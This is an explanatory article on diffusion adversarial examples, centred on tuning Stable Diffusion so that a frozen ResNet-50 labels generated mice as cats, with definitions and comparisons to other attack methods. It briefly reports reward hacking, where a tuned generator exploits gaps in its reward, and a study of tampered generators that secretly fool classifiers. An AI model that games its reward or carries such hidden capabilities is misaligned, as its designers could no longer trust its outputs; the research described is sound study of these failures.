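# Diffusion adversarial examples: images generated to fool a fixed classifier, and what they show about how it sees

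## What is a diffusion adversarial example?

A diffusion adversarial example is an image that a diffusion model generates for one class of object but a fixed classifier assigns to another. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture, usually to match a short text prompt. A classifier is a network that labels pictures, and "fixed" means that its weights don't change while someone makes images to fool it. Clark, Vicol and colleagues at Google DeepMind coined the name in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023). They tuned the generator Stable Diffusion so that a standard classifier would label its pictures for the prompt "mouse" (the prompt class) as "cat" (the target class). The animal in such a picture still has roughly the body of a mouse, and most people would presumably call it one, but its surface looks like a cat's. Clark and colleagues concluded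 that the classifier favours texture over shape, but this inference is disputed.

### From an image to 1,000 probabilities

The classifier was ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced the design in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* and trained it on ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels. The network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and slides small filters across it. Each layer outputs a stack of grids that record how strongly each filter responded at each place, and the next layer applies its own filters to that stack. The grids shrink along the way, and the last stage outputs 2,048 of them, each 7 by 7.

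The network then averages each grid into a single number, which throws away where in the grid the response occurred (though each of the 49 positions already draws on a wide area of the image, so information about layout can survive). A final layer forms 1,000 weighted sums of these averages, one score $z_k$ for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}}$$

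The label is the class with the largest $p_k$. Since the probabilities always add up to one, the network cannot output "none of these", and raising the probability of one class lowers the combined probability of the others.

The only "mouse" in the class list of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet* is the computer accessory. The closest animals on the list are probably the hamster and the guinea pig. ResNet-50 therefore has no correct label for a picture of a mouse, tuned or untuned, and what makes the case interesting is which wrong label the classifier gives. The list also has no general "cat", which is what Clark and colleagues call their target, but it has five kinds of domestic cat, from tabby to Egyptian. Their other two prompts, "bear" and "dog", fit the list better, because ImageNet has four species of bear and over a hundred breeds of dog.

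Cross-entropy measures how badly a set of predicted probabilities fits the label that someone wants. When there is one wanted class $y$, it reduces to

$$H = -\log p_y$$

With natural logarithms, a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over all 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of about 6.9 for any of them. The cross-entropy falls to 0.69 at $p_y = 0.5$ and to 0.01 at $p_y = 0.99$. During ordinary training, the target class is the photograph's true label, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower the average cross-entropy. Clark and colleagues instead froze the classifier, made "cat" the target class, and tuned the generator to raise a reward. That reward is the negative of the cross-entropy, which equals the log-probability of the target class.

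### From noise to a picture

A diffusion model learns from images that its developers have deliberately spoiled. They take a training image $x_0$, draw random noise $\epsilon$, and mix the two:

$$x_t = \alpha_t x_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

The index $t$ sets the proportions of image and noise. At small $t$ the image is nearly clean, and at the largest value, $T$, it is close to pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ takes the mixture and $t$ as input and predicts the noise that was added. Training minimizes the squared error of this prediction.

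Generation starts from pure noise, with no image underneath. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current $x_t$. Subtracting that prediction gives a guess at the clean picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)}{\alpha_t}$$

The sampler then mixes noise back into the guess, a little less than before, to get $x_{t-1}$, and repeats. Clark and colleagues used 50 such steps. The sampler doesn't stop at the first guess because a clean image predicted in one jump is typically worse than one reached by repeated steps, as Collins, French and colleagues (2025) note in *NatADiff*.

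The prompt influences every denoising step. In Stable Diffusion, a separate, pretrained text encoder (from a model called CLIP) converts the words into vectors, which the denoising network uses through cross-attention. For each location in the picture, the network computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector for each piece of the text. It then mixes in the value vectors for those pieces, weighted by how well their keys match the query. The word "mouse" can therefore change the noise prediction anywhere in the image.

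Developers usually strengthen this effect with classifier-free guidance, which despite its name has nothing to do with fooling classifiers. The sampler runs the network twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t) - w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing, t)$$

A larger weight $w$ makes the picture match the prompt more closely. For the empty prompt to work, the network must also have been trained without text. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the developers of version 1.4, which Clark and colleagues tuned, dropped the text from 10% of the training examples. The picture still may not show a mouse, because the prompt only fixes a distribution of pictures, most of them mice if the model is good. The distribution that an untuned model produces for a prompt is called its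 generator prior.

Stable Diffusion also does its denoising on a compressed version of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) observed that most of the bits in a digital image encode details that people can't perceive, and that a diffusion model working on raw pixels wastes computation on them. They first trained an encoder that compresses an image into a "latent" grid and a decoder that reconstructs the image from it. The diffusion model then learns and generates only latents, and the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. Stable Diffusion's encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, so a 512 by 512 pixel image with three colour channels becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four channels, which contains 48 times fewer numbers.

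The compression loses information, so the decoder has to supply plausible fine detail. Rombach and colleagues trained the decoder partly with a penalty on patches that look unrealistic. The diffusion model produces only a latent, which the decoder turns into pixels, so the close-up appearance of the cat-furred mouse's fur comes partly from the decoder.

### Three kinds of adversarial example

An error needs a reference, since a label can only be wrong relative to somebody's right one. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, use an oracle $o$, an idealised labeller whose answers match human judgement. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's label and $\mathcal{O}$ for the set of images that look realistic to people. An unrestricted adversarial example is then any such image on which the two disagree:

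$$A_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : f(x) \neq o(x)\}$$

The definition doesn't specify where the image comes from. Song and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a stop sign from scratch, using a different font or size so that people still recognise it but a classifier doesn't.

The older and better-known kind is the pixel-level adversarial example. It starts from an existing image $x'$, drawn from a test set $\mathcal{T}$, that the classifier labels correctly. The attacker changes it by at most a small amount $\epsilon$ (here a distance, unrelated to the noise above), after which the human label is the same and the classifier's label is wrong:

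$$A_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : \exists\, x' \in \mathcal{T},\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon,\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

Song and colleagues don't specify how to measure distance. If the limit applies to each pixel separately, the distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The pixel-level examples ($A_p$) are a subset of the unrestricted ones ($A_u$) because they all satisfy the condition for $A_u$.

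A natural adversarial example is an unaltered photograph that the classifier gets wrong. With $\mathcal{N}$ for the set of real photographs:

$$A_n = \{x \in \mathcal{N} : f(x) \neq o(x)\}$$

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues assembled a test set of such images called ImageNet-A. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), they ran a ResNet-50 on photographs that users had uploaded and discarded those it labelled correctly or got wrong with low confidence. They then manually removed pictures with several objects, which left 7,500 images in 200 classes. The set $A_n$ is different for each classifier, so *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) defines it with respect to a given target classifier. In practice, the sets overlap a great deal. DenseNet-121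 scored only about 2% on ImageNet-A, even though the images had been filtered using ResNet-50.

Natural examples are also a subset of the unrestricted ones. Whether they are a subset of pixel-level examples depends on the definition. Collins and colleagues don't require the classifier to have labelled the starting image correctly. A change of zero therefore qualifies, and every misclassified photograph is a pixel-level example of itself. Natural examples are then a subset of pixel-level examples, which are a subset of unrestricted ones. Song and colleagues' definition requires an original that the classifier labelled correctly. A photograph that was misclassified without any alteration normally has no such original, so neither the natural nor the pixel-level set contains the other. Their definition seems closer to what people usually mean, since it counts only errors that the alteration caused.

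The cat-furred mouse was generated from scratch rather than made by changing the pixels of a photograph, so it could only be an unrestricted adversarial example. Whether it is one depends on what a person sees in it, but the definition of a diffusion adversarial example mentions only the prompt. If tuning had turned the mouse into an actual cat, the image would still be one that the model generated for "mouse" and the classifier labelled "cat", but the classifier would have been right. Researchers can assume that a small pixel change preserves the true label, but they have to check the label when a picture is generated from scratch.

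Song and colleagues did so, using an earlier type of generator to make handwritten digits. For each of two defended classifiers, they generated 1,000 images per digit, all of which the classifier labeled as something other than the intended digit. They then showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority vote. The workers saw the intended digit in 86.6% of the images made against one classifier and 88.8% of those made against the other. For the digit 1, the figures were only 48.3% and 57.3%, so roughly half of those apparent successes didn't count.

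The definitions assume that the person and the classifier choose from the same list of labels, but for animals, people say "dog" where ResNet-50 has to pick a breed. It makes sense to group the classes, so that any breed counts as "dog" and any of the five cats counts as "cat". A mouse then has no group of its own.

### Inductive bias, and why errors are informative

Suppose two classifiers are trained on the same photographs of cats and mice. One learns to rely on the pattern of the fur, the other on the outline of the body. In the training photographs, every cat-shaped animal has cat-patterned fur and every mouse-shaped animal has plain fur, so both classifiers label every photograph correctly. They also agree on ordinary test photographs. They disagree on a picture of a mouse-shaped animal with tabby fur, which the first classifier labels "cat" and the second labels "mouse".

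The training photographs can't explain this difference, because both rules fit them equally well. Something else led each system to its rule, perhaps its architecture or training procedure. A learning system's inductive bias is its tendency to arrive at some ways of fitting its data rather than others that fit equally well. Generators have an inductive bias too, and Rombach and colleagues credit part of their model's success to that of its denoising network, whose convolutional structure suits data with a spatial layout.

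A correctly labelled photograph of a cat reveals little about which rule a classifier follows, because the fur, the outline and quite possibly the background all point to the same answer. Errors are more useful because they can show which cue the classifier followed when the cues disagree. Collins and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to treat ocean scenery as a sign of "shark" and so may misclassify a shark lying on sand. But such photographs are slow to find, and they usually differ from the typical case in several ways at once. With a generated image, we can compare the versions before and after tuning. If tuning changes the label from something mouse-like to "cat", and the fur visibly changes while the outline stays the same, then cat-like fur was enough to produce the label in that picture, despite the outline. A pixel-level example doesn't support such a conclusion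 on its own, because a person comparing the two versions can't see what changed.

If a classifier labels a mouse with cat-like fur as a cat, the fur was enough to fool it in that picture, but this doesn't show that the classifier normally relies on fur. It could use outline heavily on ordinary photographs and still be fooled when the fur is sufficiently cat-like. The result also depends on which changes are easy to make with the generator. If a small adjustment to Stable Diffusion's weights can change an animal's coat and only a large one can change its skeleton, tuning will tend to produce cat fur on mouse bodies even against a classifier that gives outline equal weight. Clark and colleagues offered the method as a way to study the inductive biases of both the diffusion model and the classifier.

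## How is a generator tuned so that "mouse" is classified as "cat"?

In Direct Reward Fine-Tuning (DRaFT), Clark and colleagues generate pictures with a working diffusion model, score each picture with a reward, and adjust the model's weights so that later pictures score higher. Most of their experiments reward pictures that people would find attractive. One of several shorter demonstrations uses the same algorithm with a different reward to fool a classifier.

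### The objective

The quantity to maximize is the average reward over prompts and starting noise:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\big[\,r(\mathrm{sample}(\theta, c, x_T),\, c)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, $c$ for a prompt drawn from a list, and $x_T$ for the noise that generation starts from. The function "sample" runs all the denoising steps and the decoder. Because the objective is an average, tuning changes the model rather than one picture. The tuned model can then turn any starting noise into an altered picture with the usual amount of computation, whereas optimizing a single picture means starting again for the next one.

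In the classifier experiment, the reward is $\log p_{\text{cat}}$. If the classifier gives a picture of a mouse a cat probability of 0.01, the reward is $\log 0.01 = -4.61$. If tuning raises the probability to 0.90, the reward rises to $-0.11$. The maximum reward is 0, so raising the probability further to 0.99 adds only about 0.10.

The derivatives with respect to the classifier's scores $z_k$ show where the pressure goes:

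$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial z_{\text{cat}}} = 1 - p_{\text{cat}}, \qquad \frac{\partial r}{\partial z_k} = -p_k \quad (k \neq \text{cat})$$

The pressure to raise the cat score is 0.99 when the cat probability is 0.01, and falls to 0.10 when the probability reaches 0.90. The reward also pushes each competing score down in proportion to its probability. If the classifier gives "hamster" a probability of 0.6, tuning also discourages features that raise the hamster score, so the picture can lose features as well as gain them.

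### Sending the gradient back through the sampler

To raise the reward, Clark and colleagues need to know how a small change to each weight would affect it. They compute this with backpropagation, the standard method for neural networks, which applies the chain rule backwards from the output. It first gives the effect of each pixel on the cat probability. Someone making a pixel-level adversarial example would stop there and change the pixels. Clark and colleagues carry this gradient back through the decoder to the final latent, then through the denoising steps to the weights.

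Their sampler, DDIM, keeps this simple because it adds no fresh noise along the way. At each step it mixes the network's own noise prediction back into the current guess at the clean image:

$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, c, t)$$

The starting noise is then the only random ingredient, and the same weights, prompt and noise always produce the same picture. (A sampler that does add noise at every step gave them similar results.)

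The network uses the same weights at all 50 steps, so the gradient has one term for each step:

$$\nabla_\theta r = \sum_{t=1}^{50} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x_{t-1}}\,\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial \theta}$$

From right to left, the factors are the direct effect of the weights on the latent that step $t$ produces, the effect of that latent on the final latent $x_0$, and the effect of the final latent on the reward through the decoder and the classifier. For the first step of generation, $t = 50$, the middle factor is a product of 49 matrices, one for each later step.

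The backward pass needs the intermediate results of every layer at every step, and storing them all would take far too much memory. Clark and colleagues therefore use gradient checkpointing. During generation they store only the latent that enters each step, and during the backward pass they run the network again to recover the rest, which takes extra computation. A latent for a 512 by 512 picture contains 16,384 numbers, so storing the latents for all 50 steps takes about 820,000.

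They also train only a small number of new weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues developed for language models, freezes a layer's original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices next to it:

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

A layer with 320 inputs and 320 outputs has a full matrix of 102,400 entries. With a rank of 8, $A$ is 8 by 320 and $B$ is 320 by 8, so tuning trains 5,120 numbers, or 5% as many. The rank also limits $BA$ to shifting the layer's output along eight directions. Tuning can still change the picture a lot, because Clark and colleagues adapt many layers at once.

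They put these matrices into the denoising network's feedforward layers and its cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, so tuning can change what the word "mouse" contributes to the picture. They left the text encoder and the decoder unchanged because adapting them didn't improve results in early tests.

### Why a shorter gradient works better

Clark and colleagues found that a truncated gradient works better than the complete one, even though the complete gradient accounts for the effect of the weights at every step. In the variant they call DRaFT-$K$, the gradient passes through only the last $K$ denoising steps, so the sum above stops at $t = K$. The sampler still runs all 50 steps to make the picture.

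They compared several values of $K$ using Human Preference Score v2, a network trained to predict which of two pictures people will prefer. The scores are averages over four categories of prompt, for models tuned on this same score:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.270 |
| $K = 50$ (complete gradient) | 0.303 |
| $K = 30$ | 0.312 |
| $K = 10$ | 0.343 |
| $K = 5$ | 0.350 |
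| $K = 1$ | 0.347 |

This is probably because gradients grow as $K$ increases. If each step back through the sampler enlarged the gradient by 10%, the term for the earliest step would grow about 107-fold ($1.1^{49}$), and a few huge terms could then dominate the sum. For $K$ above 30, the measured gradient was nearly at right angles to the one for $K = 1$, which is consistent with this explanation.

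Clark and colleagues tested this explanation by capping the size of the gradient. With $K = 50$, a tight cap improved performance substantially, but not to the level of $K = 1$. With $K = 1$, performance was nearly the same for caps between 0.001 and 1,000. So exploding gradients seem to explain much of the difference between the two settings, though probably not all of it.

Truncation has a drawback in principle, because it ignores how the weights affect the final picture through the early steps. But the tuning still changes those steps, since every step uses the same weights. To see where the tuning takes effect, Clark and colleagues generated pictures with the original weights for the first part of the run and the tuned weights for the last $M$ steps. The pictures changed substantially only when $M$ was at least 10 to 20 of the 50 steps, even though the gradient had come from only the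 last few. They also tried switching the tuned weights off partway through, and found that the early steps matter too. These tests used models tuned to make better-looking pictures, so the numbers could differ for a classifier reward.

The last variant, DRaFT-LV (for "low variance"), reduces the randomness in the $K = 1$ gradient. After generating a picture, Clark and colleagues add enough noise to the finished latent to take it back one step, and let the network denoise it again. They do this $n$ times with different noise and add up the reward gradients. Each picture gives several training examples without another 50-step run. With $n = 2$, this was about twice as efficient as ordinary $K = 1$ tuning for roughly 10% more computation, and it reached the best preference score of all the variants, 0.354.

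### The cat experiment

Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make the ResNet-50 classify its pictures as "cat" for all three prompts ("bear", "dog" and "mouse"). They list the same settings for all their small-scale experiments, which should include this one: 2,000 training steps with four pictures each, a LoRA rank of 8, a learning rate of 0.0004 and a guidance weight of 7.5. A run with these settings generates 8,000 pictures and takes about an hour and a half on four of Google's TPUv4 chips.

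The result is a single figure with example pictures. Clark and colleagues don't report how often the classifier labelled the generator's pictures "cat", either before or after tuning. They didn't try the tuned generator's pictures on a second classifier or ask people what the pictures showed. They repeat the finding in their slides for the 2024 ICLR conference, again without a success rate.

They also leave out some details that affect how to read the figure. They don't say which variant of DRaFT they used, so it isn't clear how many denoising steps the gradient passed through. They describe the target as one fixed class but don't say which of ImageNet's five cat labels it was.

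If the target was "tabby", for example, a picture with a probability of 0.45 for tabby and 0.45 for tiger cat would get a reward of only $-0.80$, although the classifier gives at least 0.90 to cats overall. Tuning would then push the picture away from tiger cats and towards tabbies. This could favour the features that distinguish the two, which are presumably details of the coat, since both cats are striped. A reward based on the summed probability of all five cat classes would avoid the problem.

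Another weakness of the mouse prompt is that ImageNet has no label for the animal, so the classifier's answer was already wrong before tuning. Tuning only had to change it to a different wrong answer, which is an easier test than "bear" and "dog", where it had to change a correct answer to a wrong one. We also don't know how close the original answer for "mouse" was to "cat".

Beerens and Higham (2025) report the closest later experiment with quantitative results in *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models*. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 to fool Inception-v3, another convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They were concerned that someone could distribute a tampered generator that seems to work normally but produces pictures that fool other people's classifiers. They tuned a separate model for each of ten classes, with prompts such as "Photo of a tench"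 (a freshwater fish).

The reward, unlike DRaFT's, doesn't target a specific wrong label. It is the cross-entropy of the prompt class, so it rises whenever the classifier gives the right class a lower probability. The sampler runs for 20 steps, and Beerens and Higham compute gradients only in the last ten. At each of these, they use the network to predict the finished picture in one jump, pass that prediction to the classifier, and add up the resulting gradients. They adjust the denoising network's own weights rather than adding LoRA matrices, but keep them within a distance of 0.05 of the originals.

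They then generated 100 pictures per class. The classifier's accuracy fell from 90% to 3% on tench and from 98% to 28% on English springer (a dog breed), but only from 100% to 98% on French horn. Averaged over the ten classes, it fell from 83% to 58%. Each model mostly affected only the class it was tuned on. So the method works, but much better on some classes than on others, and three prompts in a single figure aren't enough to tell whether "mouse" is an easy case or a typical one.

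The French horn result is odd because those pictures changed the most. Evidently, a large change to a picture doesn't guarantee a change of label. Beerens and Higham compared pictures made from the same starting noise before and after tuning, and the average distance was 0.27 for French horn and 0.036 for tench.

Before any tuning, the classifier in Beerens and Higham's experiment recognised only 42% of the pictures for "cassette player" and 62% of those for "gas pump". A success rate that counted errors only after tuning would credit the attack with many that were already there. Beerens and Higham looked at the tuned pictures themselves and judged them indistinguishable from the originals. They don't report a study with independent viewers.

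They chose the last ten steps because, in their view, the early steps mainly establish shape and content, while the later ones fill in the detail that matters more for fooling a classifier. If Clark and colleagues also used a short gradient, the reward affected the weights only through the steps that add detail, which might by itself favour texture over shape. Knowing which variant they used would therefore help show whether the cat-like fur reflects the classifier or the generator.

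### Over-optimisation

Tuning can also go too far. When Clark and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion to raise a score for aesthetic quality, the pictures improved at first, but later the model produced nearly the same high-scoring picture whatever the prompt or starting noise. The researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that the model scores well by exploiting a gap between the reward and what its designers wanted.

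They compared three remedies. The first, LoRA scaling, multiplies the added matrices by a constant below 1 after training, so that each layer uses $W_0 + \alpha BA$ and the model moves part of the way back to its original behaviour. Early stopping uses a version saved earlier in the run. The KL penalty (named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ) acts during training. It subtracts from the reward whenever the tuned and original networks predict different noise:

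$$\beta\,\|\epsilon_{\text{tuned}} - \epsilon_{\text{original}}\|^2$$

To compare these methods, Clark and colleagues tuned models on one preference score and evaluated them on another, PickScore. A model that has learned to make better pictures should do well on both, while one that exploits quirks of the first score should do worse on the second. LoRA scaling gave the best results. It also takes less compute to adjust, because one can try any value of $\alpha$ on a finished model, whereas each value of $\beta$ requires a new training run.

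None of these remedies directly rewards variety. Clark and colleagues tried two other methods. They randomly switched off up to 95% of the units in the aesthetic scorer during tuning, but the model still collapsed. They also rewarded differences between the pictures in a batch, which made the pictures more varied but lowered their aesthetic score, and some came out overly stylized.

They don't report whether the cat experiment collapsed in this way, but its reward has an obvious gap. The prompt doesn't appear in it, so a picture of a real cat would score at least as well as a mouse with cat-like fur. Nothing in the reward protects the mouse. If the mouse survives, that is because tuning starts from a model that already draws mice and stops before it has moved very far. (The training setup also includes weight decay, which pulls the LoRA matrices towards zero and so the model towards its original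 behaviour.)

In another of their experiments, they rewarded pictures that JPEG compresses badly, regardless of whether the pictures showed the object in the prompt. With too much tuning, the pictures filled up with fine texture and lost much of their content, and one octopus had more than eight arms.

A longer run against the ResNet-50 might therefore have produced actual cats, or a single pattern that the classifier labels "cat" with high confidence. Pictures from several points in the run, with the cat probability at each, would help show whether texture changed before shape. If it did, the published figure partly reflects when the tuning stopped. The equivalent of the PickScore test would be to run the images through a second classifier.

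### Other methods that change the generator's weights

DRaFT needs the classifier's gradient, which isn't available if the classifier only returns a label over the internet. Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization (DDPO), which Black and colleagues published in 2023, does without it. It treats generation as a series of decisions and uses a sampler that adds some noise at every step, so that each step has a known probability under the current weights. After a run, the algorithm makes the steps that led to high rewards more likely:

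$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,r(x_0, c)\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\Big]$$

The reward enters this formula only as a number, so it could be 1 when the classifier outputs "cat" and 0 otherwise. But a single number doesn't show which change to the picture would have helped. If one mouse picture in a thousand is classified as "cat", nearly every batch consists of zeros, and the model learns nothing from it. The log-probability of "cat" would be a better reward if it is available, because it is higher for a near miss than for a complete miss.

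Clark and colleagues compared DDPO with DRaFT on an aesthetic score. DDPO reached 7.4 out of 10 after scoring 50,000 pictures, and DRaFT raised the score more than 200 times faster. The DDPO figures came directly from its developers because a bug had affected the published ones. Clark and colleagues didn't run DDPO on the classifier reward, so we don't know how well it would tune a generator to make mice that are classified as cats.

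Three other methods start from an existing picture and repeat the tuning for each picture, which makes them closer to photo editing than to DRaFT. Their advantage is that the true label is known from the start, so the researchers can report an attack success rate.

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) work mainly with photographs of celebrities' faces and a small classifier, ResNet-18, that they trained to recognise 307 people. They add noise to a photograph to get its latent, then tune the latent, the diffusion model's weights, or both until the classifier gives the reconstructed face a different label. Their loss rewards a change in the classifier's output and penalises visible differences from the original, measured with LPIPS, a neural-network estimate of how different two pictures look to people.

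Tuning only the model's weights with the classifier's own gradients fooled the classifier on 99.2% of 500 pictures. In the setting labelled black-box, the gradients came from a different network, Inception-v3, and the success rate was 100%. Tuning only the latent reached 100% with the classifier's own gradients but 59.2% without them, so changing the weights seems to give the attacker more freedom.

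These rates are partly a result of the procedure, though. Wang and colleagues check the attacked classifier's label during tuning, and if it hasn't changed, they tune for another 15 steps and check again. The black-box pictures were also lower in quality. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares the statistics of two sets of pictures and is lower when they are more alike. The black-box set scored 96.9 and the white-box set 36.6, compared with 30.7 for unaltered photographs.

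On their conference poster, Wang and colleagues also report a test on three other classifiers. The black-box images transferred best, while the white-box ones tended to be overfitted to the classifier whose gradients had produced them. The DRaFT figure comes from a white-box attack on a single ResNet-50, so some of what tuning added may exploit quirks of that network.

In 2025, two groups tried to make such attacks transfer better. *TRAIL* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) updates the denoising network of Stable Diffusion 2.0 for 100 iterations on each source photograph. One part of the loss pushes the classifier away from the true label, and the other keeps the pixels close to the original. To avoid the long gradient chain, *TRAIL* stops the sampler at a random step and predicts the clean picture from there in one jump. Finally, it adds a little noise to the photograph, and the adapted model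 removes it while gradients from the classifier steer each step.

The tests of TRAIL used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In attacks on a ResNet-50, 99.0% of the altered pictures fooled it, and they fooled seven other classifiers 75.1% of the time on average. The best competing method, DiffAttack, reached 67.3% on those seven. Since TRAIL combines tuned weights with steering during generation, these results don't show how much the tuning achieves by itself.

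Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*, also tune the generator, but only to reproduce the source photograph faithfully. They train LoRA matrices on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without using the classifier. Then they freeze the weights and change either the starting latent or the numerical representation of the prompt until the classifier errs. After the LoRA stage alone, classifiers misclassified 7.6% of the pictures on average, compared with 6.8% of the original photographs. Practically all of the attack therefore comes from the second stage, so the method belongs with those that keep the weights frozen while fooling the classifier.

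The best version of this attack fooled the ResNet-50 it was built on 99.7% of the time and nine other classifiers 88.0% of the time on average. Changing the prompt representation instead of the latent kept the pictures closer to the originals but lowered the average success rate on the other classifiers to 62.1%.

Jiang and colleagues separated the two stages to avoid reward hacking. With a single reward for fooling the classifier and resembling the original, the generator can easily raise its score by giving up some of the resemblance. In their tests, putting more weight on resemblance made the pictures more faithful but the attack weaker, and the two-stage version achieved a better combination of both. They also found that sending the gradient through more than ten denoising steps made the attack less successful. This agrees with what Clark and colleagues found for preference scores, but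 here the reward came from a classifier.

They also took pictures made against a vision transformer, which has a different architecture from ResNet's, and tested them on a ResNet trained to rely more on shape. The pictures fooled it 75.5% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an ordinary ResNet-50. If they worked mainly by exploiting a preference for texture, they should have fooled the shape-trained network less often. But the attack can alter shapes and colours as well as textures, and it has no target class, so texture could still have been decisive for the cat-furred mouse.

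## How else can a diffusion model be steered towards a classifier's errors?

Researchers have also made diffusion models produce images that a classifier gets wrong without tuning the model's weights. They use the classifier to change the prompt, the starting noise or the intermediate latents, all of which affect the finished picture. Each choice makes some changes to the picture easier than others, so two methods can find different errors in the same classifier.

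The success rates are also hard to compare, because Clark and colleagues sought one particular wrong label, "cat", while most of the rates below count any wrong label.

### The text embedding

The text encoder starts by splitting a prompt into tokens (words or parts of words) and looking up a vector for each one. It then combines these token embeddings into the text embedding. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SD-NAE*, changed only the token embedding of the class name. For the prompt "A high-quality image of a cat", they would adjust the vector for "cat" and leave the other words, the starting noise and all the networks as they are. They look for the vector $\hat e$ that minimizes

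$$-\log p_y\big(G(z, \hat e)\big) + \lambda\,R(\hat e, e)$$

Here $G(z, \hat e)$ is the picture the generator makes from the starting noise $z$, and $y$ is the target class. To get any wrong label, they instead lower the log-probability of the right class. The term $R$ measures the distance between the new vector and the original $e$, which should stop "cat" from changing meaning.

Lin and colleagues note that $\lambda$ can often be zero if the run is short. They used 20 steps with a learning rate of 0.001, and their optimizer moves each entry of the vector by roughly the learning rate at each step, so each entry shifts by about 0.02 at most. To test whether shifts of this size preserve the picture's subject, they moved a class vector in a random direction, and the subject stayed the same while the shift was small. This is weak evidence because the optimizer moves the vector in whatever direction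 changes the classifier's output, not in a random one.

Their experiment therefore also included a check by eye. The classifier was a ResNet-50, and the generator was a small version of Stable Diffusion 2.1. They began with 100 random ImageNet classes, generated 100 pictures of each, and dropped every class on which the classifier scored below 90%. From the remaining 25, they picked ten that are easy to recognise, including broccoli, gorilla and hamster. For each class they prepared 20 starting noises whose pictures the classifier labelled correctly, which gave 200 runs. Because every run started from a correctly labelled picture, the errors come from the optimization.

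A run succeeded if, at any step, the picture fooled the classifier and the researchers judged that it still showed the right object. This happened in 43.5% of runs, and the first such picture appeared after about ten steps on average. Lin and colleagues call the rate a lower bound because they counted mislabelled pictures as failures if they no longer showed their class. This stricter count is more useful here, though the judges knew which object they were looking for. Lin and colleagues also report that 24 of 400 broccoli pictures made during optimization (6%) didn't look like normal broccoli, compared with 8 of 100 made before it. In that class, at least, most of the odd pictures seem to come from the generator itself.

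With the same set-up, changing the whole text embedding fooled the classifier in 20% of runs, and changing the starting noise did so in 10%. Lin and colleagues suggest that changes to the text embedding get spread over irrelevant tokens, and that the gradient doesn't propagate well through all the denoising steps back to the starting noise. Step size could also matter. The entries of the starting noise have a standard deviation of 1, so 20 optimization steps would hardly have changed it if Lin and colleagues used the same learning rate.

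Each picture took about a minute and 22 GB of GPU memory. The successful pictures differ from the originals in colour, background, viewing angle and style. Clark and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-50, but got changes in texture. The kind of change therefore seems to depend partly on which part of the generator the classifier's gradient reaches.

### The starting noise

In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) developed DOODL, a more thorough way to optimize the starting noise. They built it to improve pictures, for example by using a bird classifier's gradient to help Stable Diffusion draw species it otherwise draws poorly. To look for errors instead, one could keep the prompt "mouse" and use the cat probability as the objective.

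DOODL generates a complete picture, computes the loss on it, and sends the gradient back through all 50 steps to the starting noise. Wallace and colleagues estimate that storing every intermediate result would take nearly a terabyte of memory for the best diffusion models. DOODL doesn't even store the latent from each step, as DRaFT does, because its sampler, EDICT, can run every step exactly backwards. EDICT keeps two copies of the latent, $x$ and $y$, and updates each one using the noise that the network predicts from the other:

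$$x' = a_t x_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(y_t, c, t), \qquad y' = a_t y_t + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x', c, t)$$

The coefficients $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the step. Anyone who has $x'$ and $y'$ can compute $\epsilon_\theta(x', c, t)$ again and solve the second equation for $y_t$, then solve the first for $x_t$. (A full step also mixes the two copies slightly to keep them together, and this is reversible too.)

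The prompt stays the same throughout, and a constraint on the noise keeps the picture realistic. Stable Diffusion's starting noise contains 16,384 independent random numbers, so its length as a vector is nearly always close to $\sqrt{16{,}384} = 128$. The network was hardly ever trained on noise of a very different length, so Wallace and colleagues rescale the noise to its original length after every update. They also cap each entry of the gradient at 0.001 and add a little random noise to each update.

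This is slow. One update takes about 45 seconds on an A100 GPU, and an image typically needs 10 to 50 updates, which take about 7.5 to 37.5 minutes in total. Ordinary generation takes 6 seconds.

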